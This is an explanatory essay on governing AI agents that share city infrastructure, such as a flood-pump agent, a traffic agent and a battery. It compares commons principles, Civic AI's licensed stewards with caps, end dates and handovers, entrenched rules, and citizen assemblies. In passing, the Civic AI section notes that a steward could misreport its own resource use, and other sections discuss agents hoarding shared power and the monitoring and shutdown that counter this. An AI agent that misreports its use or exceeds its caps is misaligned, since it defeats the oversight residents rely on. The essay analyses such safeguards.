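|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 30% |
| 1% | 91% | 37% |
| 10% | 20% | 65% |

Pitt and colleagues go too far in concluding that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. In the first column, a group of honest members did best without monitoring one another, so monitoring isn't always necessary. The simulated monitor never made a mistake about what an agent had taken, so the results don't show that the principles are sufficient when monitoring is unreliable. The cost figures are more useful to a city. They support metering every agent's power use, which costs almost nothing,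 and auditing claims of need only occasionally, since audits take staff time.

### Stewards with an end date

The local spirits that inspired Tang's stewards stay in their place by nature. An AI doesn't, so Tang and Green want engineers to build in limits. Civic AI, their project's website, describes a public licence that states each steward's purpose, its end date and its caps on computing power, reach and stored data. A steward that exceeds a cap has to pause for a review, and one that wants a wider remit needs new authority and local consent. Separate infrastructure checks that stewards stay within their caps, since a steward could misreport its own use.

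Stewards work together through treaties on data formats, safety and the transfer of appeals. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a steward passes a problem upwards only if it cannot deal with serious harm to people's safety or livelihoods, and it logs why and for how long. When a steward retires, the public service continues, and the steward's successor receives institutional records, tests and aggregate data, but no private conversations. Civic AI recommends rehearsing this handover twice a year. It also expects builders to resist retiring systems they have come to identify with, and suggests term limits for the people in charge.

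The handover rule would help the river district, where a new pumping agent has no other pumping agent to learn from. But the caps in the proposal restrict the agent itself, not its claims on shared resources. A pumping agent could run on a modest computer, store little data and still reserve 20 MWh, so its licence would also need to cap the megawatt-hours it can reserve.

The proposal is also untested as a way to run infrastructure. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where Green is director of research, calls it an invitation rather than a finished framework.

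### Which rules should be hard to change?

Agents have no firm limits if they can bargain away any rule, but making every rule permanent would prevent the city from correcting its mistakes. Ghoroghi borrows a test from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock to decide which rules to entrench. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out in 1962 that under any way of making decisions, people suffer harm from decisions others take without their agreement, and reaching agreement takes time and effort. Requiring everyone's consent removes most of that harm but takes much more time and effort. For each class of decision, they would choose the procedure with the lowest total of harm and effort.

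Expected losses depend on probabilities, and experts may disagree about how often the river will flood in 2045. Ghoroghi therefore uses the highest expected loss across the probabilities that experts consider plausible. A rule belongs in the entrenched tier if, on this measure, leaving it open could cause greater losses for absent people than rigidity and delay could.

Suppose the four agents could agree among themselves to cut the hospital's minimum supply, and a bad cut would do 1,000 units of harm. Experts put the chance of a bad cut at between 1% and 10%.

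| Rule | Harm from a bad change | Chance of one | Expected harm | Highest expected cost of rigidity | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's minimum supply | 1,000 | 1–10% | 10–100 | 30 | Entrenched |
| Charging hours for vans | 20 | 10–50% | 2–10 | 40 | Ordinary |

An optimist who used the 1% figure would leave the hospital's supply in the ordinary tier, because 10 is less than 30. Under the cautious version, the supply would be entrenched, because 100 is more than 30. Someone still has to decide how much worse a patient's death is than a delayed van, and the test doesn't help with that.

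Buchanan and Tullock were hopeful about agreement on such rules, because people who disagree about a particular decision may accept a common procedure if they don't know which side they will be on next time. This argument is less convincing for floods. The tenants of the housing estate know that their basements will still be low-lying in ten years, and the owners of the shopping centre know that their building will still be on the hill. Both will bargain over the rule with their own buildings in mind, and entrenching it would then protect whichever side won.

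An end date can limit this damage. The hospital's minimum could be hard to change in any given week but come up for full review every five years, with the old rule staying in force until the city adopts a new one.

### The proposals side by side

The last column gives the failure that each element mainly addresses.

| Element | Ostrom and Pitt and colleagues | Civic AI | Ghoroghi | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
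| Scope | A defined resource and a defined group of users | One purpose, with no expansion without consent | Every agent admitted, whoever built it | Clashes |
| Claims and caps | Shares in proportion to contributions | Caps on computing, reach and data | Physical limits, with the sharing rule left open | Hoarding |
| Order of priority | Users choose how to allocate | None | Entrenched rules before ordinary ones | Unfairness, clashes |
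| Shared information | State of the resource, who took what | Common formats, safety alerts | Signed plans, predictions, meter readings | Clashes |
| Monitoring | By users or people who answer to them | Outside checks and an oversight board | An independent verifier and a log | Hoarding |
| Penalties | Small at first, then larger | Pause and review | Blocked commands, later sanctions up to exclusion | Hoarding |
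| Appeal | Quick, cheap and local | Residents can contest decisions and force repairs | People at an independent body | Unfairness |
| Amendment | By most of those affected | Fresh authority for a wider remit | Easy for ordinary rules, hard for entrenched ones | Unfairness |
| Escalation | Larger bodies around smaller ones | Upwards only if the local steward can't cope | To human adjudicators | Clashes |
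| Shutdown | Expulsion after repeated breaches | End date, handover, rehearsals | Return to a safe standing schedule | Loss of service |

The proposals differ most sharply over who deserves what. Ostrom's second principle ties benefits to contributions, because farmers who maintain a canal resent neighbours who only take water from it. In relief work, this principle would send the least help to people who can contribute least, so a housing estate that owns no solar panels and paid nothing towards the battery would come last. Contribution is a sensible basis for sharing spare capacity among the people and organisations the agents act for, but essential supplies need another rule.

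Who must agree to amend the rules is also disputed. In Ostrom's villages, the people who use a resource are mostly the same people its rules affect. In the river district, four agents use the battery, but thousands of tenants depend on it. A city that copied the simulation exactly would let the agents vote on the rules and exclude the tenants. Ghoroghi requires every class of party to consent before an entrenched rule changes, which gives tenants a say but also gives each class a veto. The electricity company could block a change that saved lives at its expense. Requiring a large majority that includes the tenants would prevent the company from blocking such a change alone.

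Another weakness of the simulation is that the head agent, which allocates the resource and imposes the penalties, also hears appeals against them. Ghoroghi's independent body is clearly better for a dispute between a water authority and an electricity company.

The difference over shutdown is easier to resolve. Ostrom wanted institutions to last, while Tang and Green want agents to retire, and a city can have both. The battery agreement might run for decades while the agents that use it are retired and replaced.

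### A relief agent with six weeks to work

Civic AI illustrates its design with an imaginary agent called the River-Steward, which handles relief after a flood. Its licence covers relief work for six weeks, and it must delete personal data after 90 days unless people choose to transfer it. A treaty with other relief agencies covers data formats, safety alerts and appeals. When a housing problem crosses a boundary, the agent refers it to a regional steward. After six weeks, it hands its maps, tests and records to the housing office and shuts down.

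A fuller account from Civic AI describes a district of night-shift workers where the agent rejects 31% of claims in 24 hours. One resident, Elena, loses her claim because she has no paper lease. The oversight board pauses the agent and withdraws an old rule about 30 days' proof. People the agent wrongly refused get an apology, compensation for late fees and faster treatment. The money comes from a reserve fund the same day.

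This covers scope, appeals and shutdown well but leaves the order of priority open. If the fund holds $100,000 and 150 households each have a valid claim for $1,000, 50 of them will have to wait, and nothing in the case determines which. Paying the quickest applicants first would favour people who aren't at work when the office opens.

The treaty also doesn't settle the worst clash in the river district. It would require the pumping agent to warn the River-Steward before flooding the road, but a warning doesn't determine whether the vans or the water should wait. Subsidiarity offers little help, since both agents are already local.

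Pausing an agent because of its refusals also takes care. Suppose its normal, reasonable rejection rate is 20%. A district with 26 claims a day would still see eight or more rejections, or at least 31%, on about one day in eight by chance. With 260 claims a day, a 31% rejection rate would almost never happen by chance. The rule for pausing an agent needs a minimum number of claims, or a small district will keep losing its relief service for no reason. But waiting for more data would have left Elena without money for longer. When there are only a few suspicious refusals, it would be better to have a person check them while the agent keeps working.

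When the agent shuts down after six weeks, some personal data may remain in storage long afterwards, and somebody has to be responsible for it. If 300 families are still in shelters at that point, the housing office will need staff to take over, as well as the files. The licence would have to specify who can extend it, for how long and on what evidence.

### Rules that nobody chose

If no public body writes the foundation, other people's choices will take its place. Kartasheva and Tomiltseva, in *AI Systems and the Possibility of Moral Decision-making in Smart Cities*, imagine a street cleaner who clears snow from a playground, photographs it and receives payment through an app. A pedestrian crossing isn't on the cleaner's list, so clearing it would earn nothing and the snow stays. The list of paid tasks has the effect of putting children on a playground ahead of pedestrians, though nobody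 decided that they matter more.

Kartasheva and Tomiltseva identify three groups that compete to shape shared social norms: governments, developers and residents. They doubt that scholars, religious organisations or state institutions could supply a complete list, because each new technology changes the norms people live by. A city can still write rules for a floodgate without a complete list, but whoever writes them needs a way to find out when a rule has stopped working.

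Ghoroghi worries that if each building and department buys its own agents on its own terms, a thousand separate contracts could become "the constitution nobody wrote". The pumping agent's limit on power might then come from a default setting that its maker chose for another city.

### Thin rules and thick ones

A *thin* foundation contains only procedures for announcing plans, keeping logs, raising objections and referring disputes. A *thick* one also contains local judgements about what matters, such as how hot an occupied room may get or whether patients on ventilators at home get the same priority as the hospital. Tang, who takes the idea of "thick" alignment from Alondra Nelson, rejects abstract universal principles in favour of local ones. Tang argues that people can't learn what they ought to want by observing the world, however accurately.

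Thin rules have practical advantages. A maker can build them into its agents once and sell the agents everywhere, and cities with different values can still exchange warnings. An early announcement is enough to resolve some clashes. But if the water will arrive before the last car leaves, thin rules can only send the dispute to an arbiter, who has no agreed standard for deciding it.

Procedures also favour some parties. A 60-second deadline for objections suits the agent with the fastest software, and a majority vote among claimants lets two districts outvote a hospital.

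Thick rules bring a different risk, because they may differ between cities. The agent of a regional water authority that serves five cities could face five orders of priority. Civic AI warns against too many standards and recommends a minimal common core, with adapters between systems and compliance tests. Cities could therefore share regional procedures and keep their own values. This does not work when a resource crosses a city boundary. If two cities share a feeder that can power only one hospital, they cannot each put their own first, so they need a common order of priority for that feeder, even if they disagree about other things.

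Local values may be the values of only a local majority. Civic AI proposes that existing bodies such as unions, churches and neighbourhood associations lead rather than just respond to consultations. These bodies know things that a city office doesn't, but they represent their members, and recent arrivals may not belong to any of them.

### What public deliberation can settle

Taiwan has used a large assembly to write rules about online advertisements for investment scams that used deepfakes of famous people. According to Tang, who helped convene it, the government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part. Anyone could help set the agenda through Polis, an online tool in which people agree or disagree with one another's statements but cannot reply to them. Then 447 citizens, chosen to match the population, met in 44 online groups of about ten. AI tools transcribed the discussions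 and combined the proposals. One proposal made platforms liable for the full amount victims lost, and another slowed connections to platforms that broke the rules.

According to Tang (2026), 85% of participants endorsed the main package and the rest said they could live with it. The legislature passed amendments within months, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Tang attributes the drop to giving people a voice, but the new legal duties on platforms are at least as likely a cause, and officials could have written them without an assembly. The best evidence for the assembly is that it produced a detailed package with broad support in a short time.

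Scams are also an easier subject than a power shortage, because almost everyone in the room was a possible victim and most of the burden fell on platforms and criminals outside it. An assembly on the river district's order of service would include people from both the estate and the hill, and keeping the power on for one group would mean an evening outage for the other.

Tang's other examples suggest that deliberation can sometimes get around such a conflict. When rival petitions demanded that Taiwan change or keep its time zone, small groups found that both sides wanted the world to see Taiwan as distinct, and proposed cheaper ways to achieve that. Residents who disagree about whether the estate or the hospital comes first might likewise find that both sides could support a second generator. They would still have to decide which comes first if the generator couldn't arrive before the next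 storm.

Research on public space in Montréal found more mixed results. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes 28 residents who gave interviews and then rated and ranked images of streets, partly in small groups. They agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others. Mushkani argues that a city should document and govern the remaining disagreement instead of treating it as noise in the data.

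Another part of the project shows how easily a city could hide such uncertainty. Thirty community organisations helped to produce a dataset for training an image generator on local preferences. Residents then compared pictures from the newly trained model with pictures from the original. They preferred the new model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The city could truthfully announce that residents chose the new model in 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference, without mentioning that more than half of all judgements expressed none.

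These were small studies of pictures, and people may argue differently about who gets power in a storm. The studies still support keeping two documents after an assembly, one with the rules people accepted and one with the points they still disagreed on and their reasons. Elected officials could then openly decide the contested points before the storm, rather than leaving the agents to settle them during it.

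### What would a reasonable person do?

Even a careful assembly will miss some situations. Courts have long handled such gaps in negligence cases by asking whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have, so they don't need a rule for every accident. Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, calls for software that applies a similar standard to a city's AI.

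One version of the legal test comes from the American judge Learned Hand in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose the pumping agent could wait five minutes to confirm that the road is empty, but waiting would cause $20,000 of extra water damage. If there is a 2% chance that a car is still there, and opening the gate on it would do $5 million of harm, the expected loss from opening the gate without checking is $100,000. Opening it without checking would be unreasonable, because that loss is larger than the damage from waiting.

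Mushkani's design has four stages. Software first interprets the request and the sensor data. It then finds the relevant bylaws, court decisions and public standards, tests the proposed action against them and issues a penalty signal if the action falls short. Finally, the agent learns from the penalty. Residents would set the thresholds over several months of online discussion. In one example, an agent responding to a flood plans to send traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The software flags the unequal burden, and the agent revises the plan until it meets the city's fairness measures. Hand's formula alone wouldn't reveal the unequal burden, because it adds up the harm regardless of who suffers it.

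The standard's flexibility is attractive, but it also makes the standard an unreliable way to prevent clashes. Two agents could each take a reasonable view and choose incompatible actions, as two reasonable drivers can when they meet at a narrow bridge. Courts also judge reasonableness after the event, with time to hear both sides. An agent that kept revising its plan while the river rose might still be revising when the road flooded. Reasonableness is therefore better suited to appeals, slow decisions and reviews after a storm than to decisions made during one.

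Mushkani describes the design as exploratory and has not tested it. The paper acknowledges that public discussions can be unrepresentative, that technical detail may exclude many residents, and that people could manipulate the process. It recommends piloting the design in a single domain and giving AI little autonomy at first, so that AI proposes options and people choose among them.

### Who can make the rules binding?

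An assembly can propose an order of priority, but it can't make a private electricity company follow it. Taiwan's proposals took effect because a national legislature had power over the platforms. In the river district, the city council controls only one of the four principals, the transport department.

Purchasing rules would cover some of this. Civic AI suggests that governments buy AI only if outsiders can audit it, it works with other systems, and citizen assemblies govern it. These rules could bind the three public bodies if they all adopted them. The company would need a different obligation, such as a condition in its operating licence or in the agreement that connects it to the battery. A state law could bind all four, and would also settle who has authority when their agents disagree.

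Ghoroghi notes that the EU AI Act assesses AI systems and providers one at a time. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so the traffic, grid and pumping agents might all need assessments. Even if each agent passed, the gate could still open onto a road full of cars, because no assessment expressly covers what separately compliant agents do together. Ghoroghi compares this to banking, where regulators once checked whether each firm was solvent and later learned to monitor the stability of the whole system.

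The verifier might also count as high-risk, so a city could face an assessment of both the verifier and the agents it checks. The Act, as adopted in 2024, scheduled the main duties for these uses to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A city that signs a contract for such a system needs to confirm which date applies, but the gap between the agents would remain under either date.

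A regulator could start to close this gap by requiring a joint test before agents share critical equipment. The owners would run all four agents together through simulated storms, including one in which the water arrives too early, and publish which rules the agents broke. They would have to repeat the test whenever an owner replaced an agent. Someone other than the four owners would also need the power to keep a new agent disconnected until it passed.
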